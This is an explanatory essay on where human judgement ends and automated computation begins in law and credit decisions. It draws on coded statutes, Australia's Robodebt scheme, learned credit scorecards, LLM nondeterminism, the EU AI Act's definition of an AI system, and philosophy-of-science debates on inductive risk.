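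The range somewhat exaggerates how much programmers disagree, because the researchers had told some of them to apply the letter of the law and others its intent. The programmers also had no legal training. Still, any programmer whose instructions don't say how to count a continuous stretch of speeding has to decide. The researchers recommended detailed specifications and rigorous testing, which seems right, though whoever writes the specification then makes those decisions. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads where their own software enforced the speed limit, all said no except one, who would have agreed if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

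### Clear words in an unclear order

Italy's electoral law has a different kind of gap, which concerns the order of steps. After a general election, officials distribute each party's or coalition's national total of proportional seats among 27 constituencies. Within a constituency, whole-number division settles most of the seats, and the rest go to the parties with the largest remainders. A party that has already reached its national total drops out. The law doesn't specify whether officials should finish one constituency before starting the next. If they do, a party may reach its total early and miss out on seats in later constituencies.

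Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, programmed three readings of Italy's electoral law and ran them on the votes from the 2022 election. Under the constituency-by-constituency reading, reversing the order of the constituencies replaced six deputies. A thousand random orders produced 560 different results, and 29% of them left one or two seats that no rule in the text could fill. The reading that Italian officials use doesn't depend on the order, unless there are ties. Even in the order the electoral office uses to list the constituencies, the constituency-by-constituency reading would have replaced four of the deputies elected under the officials' reading.

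These readings can be written as algorithms, but Coppola does not claim that a court would accept each of them. The national party totals also stay the same under the procedures that officials have documented. But he points out that no word in the provision is obscure, and he cites an election in New South Wales where certified counting software followed a defective reading of an ambiguous law and changed the result of a council contest.

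Drafting the law as code from the start might not prevent all such problems. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), which examines numerical rules in European traffic law, concludes that some of these problems could have gone unnoticed even if legislators had written the law in a simplified programming notation. One rule lets lorry drivers extend their daily driving time twice a week. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) warns that whoever applies the rule can sometimes choose which of two neighbouring weeks an extended period counts towards. The regulation also does not account for leap seconds, so an authority could fine a driver who broke no rule.

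One benefit of writing a program is that it forces someone to face questions that lawyers can overlook for years. Coppola cites recent work in which researchers used language models to help formalise statutes and again found defects that reading alone had missed. A language model could easily write both the variation test and the shortfall test, and show the credit committee that it has to choose between them. But if a programmer asks for one program and runs whatever the model returns, the model has settled what "irregular" means. The bank would then have broken a strong ban before the program processed any applications.

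### Checking the translation

Putting a lawyer on the team may not be enough to prevent errors. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells members of the public how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice.

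They were students, so experienced staff might do better, but Escher and colleagues note that many real projects also have short deadlines and nobody trained in both fields. They mention a Colorado benefits system that asked people applying for food aid whether they were "beggars", a word that does not appear in the relevant law.

A lawyer could instead review the finished code. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for legislation, describes a study in which French lawyers examined code for a piece of US tax law after a two-hour crash course. The researchers had planted a bug in the code. Of the seven lawyers who said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, two spotted the bug. The researchers found this very encouraging after so little training, but the other five missed an error that could matter to taxpayers.

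Even a correct translation of a rule into code can go out of date, because courts keep reinterpreting the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives this as one reason much legislation is hard to code. It proposes keeping the ordinary text alongside the code, and coding only the conduct that a machine must require or prevent.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because of how it handled missing data. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The scheme divided such a figure by the number of fortnights it covered and compared this average with the income the person had reported.

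Suppose a student earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The program divides her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore counts A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the thirteen fortnights when she received benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, she appears to have received A$425 too much each time, or A$5,525 in all, although she owes nothing.

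The arithmetic is correct, and averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. But people who move on and off benefits often have irregular pay.

The department wrote to people about the discrepancies and left it to them to show that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some could not reply because of disability or distress. Certain markers on vulnerable people's files should have kept them out of the scheme or got them more help, but the markers often lapsed.

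*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's final report on the scheme, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020, as The New Daily (2023) reports. The government also reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

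Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a royal commission that reported in July 2023. In her preface, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

The commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether Robodebt was legal, so it would be wrong to describe the scheme as a programmer's private reading of the law that nobody noticed. Escher and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, add that its developers could have followed standards from lawyers and state officials but put savings first. People made many judgements, and made them badly, but no official had to check whether a particular person had earned the money evenly before raising a debt that depended on it.

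### Two legal responses

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act, such as a permit or a demand for payment, entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion if it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. In a few areas, such as the marking of state examinations, courts also leave the authority to make the final decision on whether those conditions are met, which is called a margin of assessment.

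This line follows legal authority rather than the need for interpretation, so it separates judgement from execution less cleanly than it appears to. If a German statute used the words "irregular income", their vagueness alone would not create a margin of assessment. German courts normally assume that such a term has one correct reading and check for themselves whether the authority found it. The programmer's choice of test would therefore not count legally as a choice, and Section 35a could allow a fully automated variation test, at least until a court ruled that the shortfall test was the correct reading.

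Section 24 of the same Act deals more directly with the individual case. It requires an authority that uses automatic systems to issue decisions to take account of relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated process would not have found. Such a duty would have helped the Australian student more than a ban on automating discretion, because how much she earned in a fortnight is a question of fact and involves no discretion.

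Britain's regulator, the ICO, instead asks whether the system made a decision. Its draft guidance of March 2026 defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome "reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Making a decision must involve some evaluation of personal information, beyond applying a rule that a human has already set. The draft therefore attributes the decision to reject the payment card to a human and the decision to refuse the tenancy to the system.

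The irregular-income program fits both descriptions. It applies a 25% limit that a person set in advance, just like the list of accepted cards, but it also draws a conclusion about somebody from a year of her bank statements, much as the lettings platform does. The comparison with the lettings platform seems better because the outcome depends on an analysis of her finances, but the draft gives no test for when a rule is too complex to count as the human's own decision.

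The safeguards for automated decisions, including the rights to human intervention and to contest the result, apply only if the system is making a decision, so a lender has a reason to describe its software as merely applying a rule. The people behind Robodebt could have described dividing by 26 in the same way. The ICO would probably have rejected that description, since the draft lists working out a tax liability and issuing a penalty among decisions with legal effects, but a clearer test of what counts as a decision would still be useful.

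The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026 and had not published the final version by late November. Its online advertising report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still refers to "forthcoming" guidance on automated decisions.

### Whether people had already judged

Someone who believes in a clean line between human judgement and automated computation can accept all these examples. A person chose the variation test and the division by 26. On this view, the human judgement came earlier and the machine only carried it out. Huq's point about classifiers, which Cox discusses, is similar. The argument is more convincing here than for a learned model, because every number in these programs came from somebody who could in principle be asked about it.

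This reply works for the payment cards. Whoever drew up the list knew the only fact that matters, the type of card, so there was nothing left to consider when a customer reached the till. But whoever chose 25% for the variation test might have had freelance workers in mind, and never asked whether a salaried woman with a December bonus is a bad risk. He decided how much monthly variation to allow, but not whether her income is irregular in the sense that worried the committee. That question was still open when her application arrived, and the application was refused without anyone having considered it.

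Rigid rules are much older than computers, and a clerk with a rulebook might have refused her too. But a clerk can notice the word "bonus" on a statement and take the file to a manager, though many wouldn't. The program can refer the file only if someone has already thought of bonuses, and in that case the problem probably wouldn't have arisen.

If the coding choices were the real judgement, as the reply claims, the people who made them needed the authority to do so, and the bank's programmers have no authority over lending. The speed-limit researchers warned against outsourcing the coding of laws because details that seem minor require decisions by someone with rule-making power. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* similarly argues that a public authority may be liable for an arbitrary decision if nobody justified the reading that the programmer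 chose. Publishing an account of how the program works doesn't justify that reading.

The bank could make the reply true by running both tests on a few hundred old applications before using the rule. Where the results differ, a lending manager would decide which outcomes he is prepared to defend. Annual bonuses are common, so he would very probably come across an application that includes one. He would then have considered a case like the applicant's before she applied, and she would have someone to complain to. Old applications won't cover every situation, though, so the bank would also need to let her explain what the program missed and have somebody read her explanation.

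## What a model learned from data adds

Every number in the irregular-income program came from somebody the applicant could in principle complain to. With a learned model, people choose a procedure that calculates the numbers from records of other people's loans.

### Where the 12% comes from

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, describe learning in the terms of statistical learning theory. For a lender's model, four things matter:

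- The *examples* are past loans. Each has inputs, such as income and number of late payments, and a known outcome.
- The *family of functions*, or hypothesis space, contains every formula that the training procedure may choose from.
- The *loss* is a number that measures how far a formula's predictions were from what happened.
- The *parameters* are the numbers that distinguish one formula in the family from another. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest total loss.

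Suppose the bank's records include 1,000 borrowers with about the applicant's income and one late payment, and 120 of them defaulted. The model has to give everyone in this group the same probability of default, p. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so each defaulter adds −ln(p) and each person who repaid adds −ln(1 − p). The total for the group is:

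120 × −ln(p) + 880 × −ln(1 − p)

This comes to 405 if p is 5%, 389 if p is 20% and a minimum of 367 if p is 12%, so the applicant scores 12%. If only 80 of those borrowers had defaulted, she would have scored 8% and passed under the same policy and code.

Most models can't treat each combination of inputs as a separate group, because there would be too few borrowers in each. *Logistic regression*, a standard method in credit scoring, uses one formula for everybody:

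probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × late payments

Training sets b, w₁ and w₂. The weight w₂ applies to every applicant, so this woman's score depends partly on people whose circumstances were nothing like hers. The records also don't include the reasons for late payments, so the same weight applies whether borrowers paid late because of their employers, because they forgot or because they had run out of money.

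People at the bank chose the old loans, the inputs, the formula and the loss, but nobody chose w₂ or decided that those three kinds of borrower should count the same.

### The applicant's points

Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard is a table of points that a lender adds up, and more points mean a safer borrower. A computer did much of the design work for the semi-automated scorecard, while the manual one relied on the researchers' own choices. Ignoring differences of currency, and assuming that the applicant paid between 30 and 59 days late, the relevant lines are these:

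| Entry on the file | Semi-automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income of 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly income missing | 3 | 2 |
| No payment 30–59 days late | 8 | 8 |
| One such payment | −13 | −14 |
| Two or more | −28 | −29 |

On the semi-automated scorecard, she gets 0 points for her income and −13 for the late payment. With a clean record she would have received 8 instead of −13, so the late payment lowers her score by 21 points. The researchers scaled the points so that every 20 doubles the odds of repayment, so one late payment slightly more than halves them. If the bank used this scorecard and her estimated risk was 12%, it would be about 6% without the late payment.

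People with one such payment were about 2.4 times as common among the borrowers who defaulted as among the rest. On its own, that ratio would be worth about −25 points. The regression gives −13 because it fits all the inputs together, and the others, which include more serious late payments, presumably carry some of the same information. The manual scorecard starts from the same ratio but gives −14 because it scores the other inputs a little differently.

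More strangely, an applicant whose income is missing gets more points than one who earns 6,000 a month. A credit committee would be unlikely to write that rule, but it follows from the records, in which 5.5% of people with no recorded income defaulted, compared with 6.4% of those who earned between about 5,400 and 7,100. The researchers had required the points to rise with income, but they exempted missing values.

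### Five levels of inference

Poretschkin and Naeven assign systems to levels according to how much the data influence the way a system turns input into output. The examples in the right-hand column apply their levels to the bank.

| Level | What comes from the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fixed mapping | Nothing | The income check |
| 1. Parametric adaptation | The numbers in a formula that people wrote | Logistic regression with inputs and income bands that people chose |
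| 2. Structural selection | The choice among options that people listed | A procedure that picks the most useful inputs from a list |
| 3. Structural construction | The rules or comparisons themselves | A program that draws its own income bands |
| 4. Representational construction | The features that describe a case | A language model that reads bank statements |

Level 3 has two varieties. A *decision tree* sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and produces rules that somebody can print and read. A method that compares an applicant with the most similar past borrowers may never produce any rules. At Level 4, even the features come from training, so the model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "late payment".

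Both scorecards end with logistic regression, but the researchers prepared the inputs differently. In the semi-automated scorecard, a decision tree set the income bands by repeatedly choosing the boundary that best separated defaulters from other borrowers. Another procedure then added inputs one at a time, as long as each improved the model by a set amount. In the manual scorecard, the researchers set the bands themselves after studying tables of default rates, and kept the inputs that passed a fixed test of usefulness. The tree's band for the applicant's income ran from 5,563.50 to 6,550.50, and the researchers' band ran from 5,000 to 7,000.

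Poretschkin and Naeven grade a whole workflow by its highest-level component, so they place the semi-automated scorecard at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1. Somebody who looked only at the final regression would miss the difference. The two scorecards also perform almost equally well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the semi-automated scorecard ranks the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time, and the manual one 85.0%.

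An expert can also lower a system's level by replacing the tree's boundaries with her own, which Poretschkin and Naeven say "destroys the capability to infer". If she only merges two similar income bands, the tree's structure survives and the system stays at Level 3.

That description of what is left seems too strong. The weight of a late payment would still come from the data, and so would the choice of inputs, unless the expert made that choice as well. The hand-drawn bands may also involve little judgement. The researchers adjusted them to maximise a measure of how well they separate good borrowers from bad, which is much the same goal as the one used to fit the tree. A clerk with clear enough instructions could have done this without knowing anything about lending. A person who takes over a procedure from a program exercises judgement only if she sometimes departs from it, for example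 because a band would be hard to justify to a customer.

### Randomness, determinism and learning

Randomness and learning are separate properties, though people sometimes treat unpredictable output as a sign that a machine is doing more than following instructions. A coin toss is random but involves no learning, and a scorecard whose weights were learned from data and then fixed always gives the same score for the same inputs.

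At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. Their paper, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace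 as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, whose size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

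If a bank asked a language model to answer "approve" or "refuse", and the two answers were almost equally likely, an applicant's result could therefore be as arbitrary as the coin toss, because it could depend on how many other people were using the server.

He's team rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Ordinary software still has the problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reports that when one prompt was run in five different batches, one answer differed from the others, starting at token 58. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results also vary with the type and number of processors, though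 higher numerical precision helps a lot. A bank that wanted to replay last year's refusals would therefore need to keep more than the model. Still, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) seems right to call exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit.

Solving that problem would make a disputed refusal easier to investigate, but it would not change where the criteria came from. He's team changed the order of some additions but not the model's learned parameters. A language model that assessed a late payment the same way every time would still be applying a standard that nobody had stated.

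### The AI Act's test

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the AI systems it covers from other software by their ability to infer. Under Article 3, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. According to Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people. The European Commission reads "infers how" as referring mainly to the stage when a system is built. On that reading, a scoring model can qualify as an AI system even if it learns nothing after a bank installs it.

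The Commission's guidelines make it doubtful that a scorecard counts as an AI system, even though its weights come from training on data. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve optimisation or "accelerate and approximate" established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression". It explains that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Recital 12 says nearly the opposite, that an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling.

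It isn't clear whether the paragraph excludes logistic regression itself or only software that makes such methods run faster. Poretschkin and Naeven suggest that if it excludes regression itself, Level 1 systems might fall outside the Act, Levels 3 and 4 would be inside, and Level 2 would be uncertain. But they point out that someone could argue that fitting parameters already derives a model from data, which would bring in Level 1 as well.

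The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), argues for the narrower exclusion. Paragraph 45 of the guidelines contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its decision-making model. The ICCL says that using logistic regression to decide about people involves adjusting the model, so it remains covered. It also objects to the contradiction with recital 12. The Commission suggests, as one of its reasons, that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. The ICCL calls this reason "bizarre" and says the age of a method should be irrelevant.

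This criticism is persuasive. The weight of a late payment comes from the data whether statisticians invented the method last year or decades ago. Long use might justify regulating a technique more lightly, because lenders and supervisors know its faults, but that argument is about risk, not about whether the technique infers. The ICCL published its objections in February 2025, but the version the Commission adopted in July still contained the disputed sentences.

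Some of the confusion may come from a compromise. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission's departments delayed the guidelines because they disagreed about logistic regression and its use in credit scoring. An earlier draft of the Act listed logistic regression as machine learning, according to Poretschkin and Naeven, but the final text names no specific methods. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report found no obvious logic in guidelines that include hand-written expert systems but may leave out some models that learned from data.

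The answer matters to lenders because the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply only to software that counts as an AI system. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but exempts systems that don't materially influence the outcome. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement that Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

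In November 2025, ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees large banks, wrote that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the ECB has since proposed that regression models for credit scoring should generally not be treated as high-risk AI, because they are transparent and well established. That would place the exemption in the assessment of risk, where it belongs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the definition means.

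Until it does, a bank with a semi-automated scorecard has a reason to redraw the income bands and choose the inputs by hand, because it could then argue that its scorecard was a Level 1 system and no longer AI. The applicant would lose 14 points for her late payment instead of 13, but still nobody would have decided how many points to deduct for a late payment.

### Algorithms that revise their own rules

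France's constitutional court treated the problem as one of control. A 2018 law allowed public authorities to make some decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. A group of senators objected that "self-learning" algorithms could revise the rules they apply, so an authority would not know which rules it had used. They also argued that the authority would in effect hand its rule-making power to the software.

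The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld this part of the law but read limits into it. The algorithm may assess a person's situation only by rules and criteria the authority has defined in advance. The authority must also control the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. The court concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's "control and validation" cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

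The authority also has to disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it can't describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely on the algorithm alone. When somebody appeals, the authority has to reconsider the case without relying exclusively on the algorithm. The system may not process sensitive data, such as health records.

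The ruling concerns public authorities, so it would not bind the bank, but its test helps separate two kinds of learning. A model fails the test if it keeps adjusting its weights while in use and nobody checks them, whereas a model that the authority trains, examines and then freezes does not revise its own rules. Banks' credit models are generally frozen before use, and ECB Banking Supervision found no self-learning after deployment in the banks' systems it looked at.

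It is less certain whether a frozen model meets the requirement that criteria be "defined in advance" by the authority. The −13 was fixed before the applicant applied, but fixing a number is not quite the same as defining a criterion if the people who installed the model never looked at the number. The duty to explain is probably harder to meet. An official can explain a scorecard line by line, but might be able to describe a large neural network only in general terms, even if its weights had not changed for years.

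### Whether the machine judged

A machine can apply a number that no person wrote without making a judgement. Albert and Brown's threshold, which looks for output that goes beyond what a system's creators intended, roughly implies the opposite. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who earns less than the median income of last year's applicants. Nobody wrote that figure, and it changes every year, but nobody would say that the spreadsheet had judged the applicants, because the committee had decided what to measure and the spreadsheet only calculated it.

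A defender of the scorecard could say the same about the −13, arguing that the committee decided a late payment should count for as much as it helps to predict default, and that training measured how much that is. This defence has some force, particularly if the committee did decide this. In the example, though, the committee wrote "sound payment record" in its policy. Somebody chose to replace that with a prediction about default, just as somebody chose to replace "irregular" with a 25% limit.

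The comparison with the median fails after that point. Telling a spreadsheet to find the median fully determines the answer, apart from any slips, but telling a training procedure to predict default doesn't determine the criteria, because different sets of criteria can predict almost equally well. For example, the semi-automated scorecard uses an applicant's debts and living costs as a share of income, while the manual one instead uses the number of property loans. Somebody with four property loans loses 8 points on the manual scorecard and none for that reason on the semi-automated one. Neither the goal of predicting default nor the bank's policy does much to favour either version. The choice came from details of the procedure, such as how much an extra input had to improve the predictions to be included.

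So training can settle questions that people left open, which a strong ban on machine judgement forbids. But since nobody is accountable for the result, it would be more accurate to say that the question was settled without anyone judging it. This may be worse for the applicant than a machine's judgement, because there is no reasoning to dispute, only a pattern in other people's loans.

Somebody at the bank could still take responsibility for the criterion afterwards, and the five levels matter more for this than for the score itself. A risk manager who reads the scorecard can see that a missing income earns more points than an income of 6,000 a month. He can remove that line, or keep it and explain why. He can do the same with the −13, perhaps after asking whether he would be comfortable defending it to someone whose employer had paid her late. He won't learn from the line why this applicant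 was late, but he will know what the bank is assuming about her.

A language model has no such line to read. The manager can submit the same file with and without the late payment and see whether the answer changes. He can also prompt the model to explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. If he tested hundreds of files this way and approved the results, he would be taking responsibility for a pattern he had seen in those files, which might not hold for the next applicant.

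## From a probability to a decision

Nobody at the bank chose how much one late payment should count, but perhaps nobody needed to if the score is only a forecast. The model estimates how likely the applicant is to default. People decide how bad a default would be, and how bad it would be to reject someone who would have repaid. Leaving probabilities to machines and values to people is probably the most attractive version of the clean line, because a bank could use any model that forecasts well, however opaque, and still claim that people did all the judging.

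In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) build a theory of how AI affects this division. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and they argue that all recent progress in AI is progress in prediction. They use "judgement" to mean working out the payoff from each action in each situation that might arise.

Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card transaction. It would approve a transaction it knew was genuine and refuse one it knew was fraudulent. When it isn't sure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing a genuine customer or paying a thief. Working that out takes effort. A good forecast reduces the effort, because people can concentrate on the situation they are probably in, but they still have to work out what each choice would gain or lose.

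Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can do this part because, in 2019, AI had no way to work out what people value beyond rudimentary experiments. That reason has weakened. A current language model can readily suggest what a lost customer costs a bank and give reasons for the figure, though somebody at the bank would still have to adopt it before it became the bank's own. Agrawal and colleagues also accept that programmers can build judgement into a machine once people have worked out the payoffs. They speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, where people already know the best action, and the rarest, where nobody can do better than a default rule, while people keep the cases in between.

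### Deriving the cut-off

A risk manager could put this division into practice with two figures, the cost R of refusing a borrower who would have repaid and the cost D of lending to one who defaults. Let p be the probability of default.

- If the bank lends, it loses D with probability p, so the expected cost is p × D.
- If the bank refuses, it loses R with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × R.

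Refusing is the cheaper choice when

p × D > (1 − p) × R

Adding p × R to both sides gives p × (R + D) > R, so the bank should refuse when

p > R / (R + D)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a good borrower brings in 1,000 euros of profit and a default costs 9,000. The cut-off is then 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. If the credit committee raises R to 3,000, perhaps because people who are refused a loan also move their savings elsewhere, the cut-off becomes 3,000 / 12,000, or 25%. An applicant with a score of 18% gets a different answer under each:

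| Cost of refusing a good borrower | Cut-off | Expected cost of lending | Expected cost of refusing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.18 × 9,000 = 1,620 | 0.82 × 1,000 = 820 | Refuse |
| 3,000 | 25% | 0.18 × 9,000 = 1,620 | 0.82 × 3,000 = 2,460 | Lend |

The model, the applicant and the cost of a default are the same in both rows. The woman with the late payment, at 12%, would also get her loan under the higher cut-off. Lending to her breaks even when R is about 1,227 euros, so the bank refuses her if it values a good customer at 1,000 euros but would approve her if it valued one at roughly 230 euros more.

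Doubling both R and D leaves the cut-off unchanged, because only their ratio matters. Any cut-off therefore implies a ratio. A manager who sets the cut-off at 10% by instinct, or copies it from another bank, is in effect treating one default as nine times as bad as turning away one good borrower. He may never have thought about that ratio, and might not defend it if asked.

The formula doesn't specify whose losses belong in R. The bank loses profit, but the applicant may lose the car she needs to get to work, and counting her loss would raise the cut-off. The formula also assumes that every default costs the same and that the bank must either lend the full sum or refuse. A bank could relax both assumptions with a little more arithmetic.

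Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, divides the work more finely. At the bank, the 12% would be a prediction, and comparing it with 10% would be an evaluation, an assessment of a case against some criterion. Organisational judgement is deciding which grounds matter, for example whether the likelihood of default should decide the case of someone who has paid late once. Authorisation is deciding that those grounds are good enough to commit the bank. The two-part division tends to hide the question about grounds, because the bank has already agreed to treat lending as a bet on default before anyone chooses R and D. Hill also points out that thresholds can change who decides in practice. A manager who moves the line from 10% to 25% changes the outcome for every applicant in between, which is probably more outcomes than the loan officer will change in a year.

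### Whether anyone can stop at the probability

Philosophers of science argued about the same division of labour in the 1950s, with scientists in the place of the model. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that scientists can't leave value judgements to other people. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be much more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

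Rudner thought the point applied to all of science. Statisticians have to choose a level of significance, which sets how often they will accept a false result, and he quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wondered what probability Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them the question in that form.

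Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist has to say whether a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be very sure, but a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys could manage with less. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, one of them may get the wrong advice. The strictest standard would be too strict for everyone else. The scientist should give both of them the same probability and let each apply their own values.

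This is a good argument for credit scores. tagesschau's *EuGH* reports that SCHUFA, the agency that scored OQ, supplies assessments to about 10,000 businesses, including banks, mail-order firms, mobile phone companies and energy suppliers. A phone company that might lose 300 euros and a bank that might lose 9,000 have no reason to share a cut-off. If SCHUFA labelled people "creditworthy" or "not creditworthy", it would be choosing R and D for all of these businesses.

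Rudner had already considered the idea that scientists should only report probabilities. He answered that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. This can matter in lending. The bank's 12% came from 1,000 similar borrowers, 120 of whom defaulted. If the bank had records of only 100 such borrowers, 12 of whom defaulted, the usual margin of error would run from about 6% to 18%, a range that includes the 10% cut-off. Somebody would have to decide whether to use the 12% or collect more data first, and that depends partly on how a wrong figure would affect applicants.

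Jeffrey replied that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He maintained only that they couldn't save the view that scientists accept hypotheses. In a footnote, he added that the problem might return when choosing a method for assigning probabilities, a choice the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had called a practical decision.

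The objection is less damaging for a bank than for a theory of science. If the committee thinks the true default rate is equally likely to be 6% or 18%, the expected cost of lending is the same as at 12%. The formula uses only that average, so the bank doesn't need an endless series of probabilities about probabilities. Somebody must still choose the method that produces the average and decide when to stop collecting data.

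In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An adviser may have a careful spread of probabilities and still have to turn it into something a minister or loan officer can use.

### Values inside the number

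In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) takes the term *inductive risk* from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argues that scientists also run such risks before they report a result, when they choose a method, classify their evidence and interpret it. Outsiders never hear about many of these choices. This is a serious problem for Jeffrey's proposal, because people who use a probability can't weigh risks they don't know about.

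Her best example concerns dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats, which became central to how regulators set limits. Pathologists classified the same slides of rat liver three times, once for the original study, once in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and once in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists on the 1990 panel couldn't agree on many of the slides and decided those by majority vote.

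A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxins look safer, which may lead to rules that fail to protect the public, while calling them all cancerous may lead to unnecessary rules that burden industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would usually help, but in this study the slides from the higher doses also showed signs of liver poisoning, so experts could recognise them. Douglas accepts that a pathologist's values may affect how much evidence she requires before she calls a growth cancerous, but does not count those values as evidence that it is.

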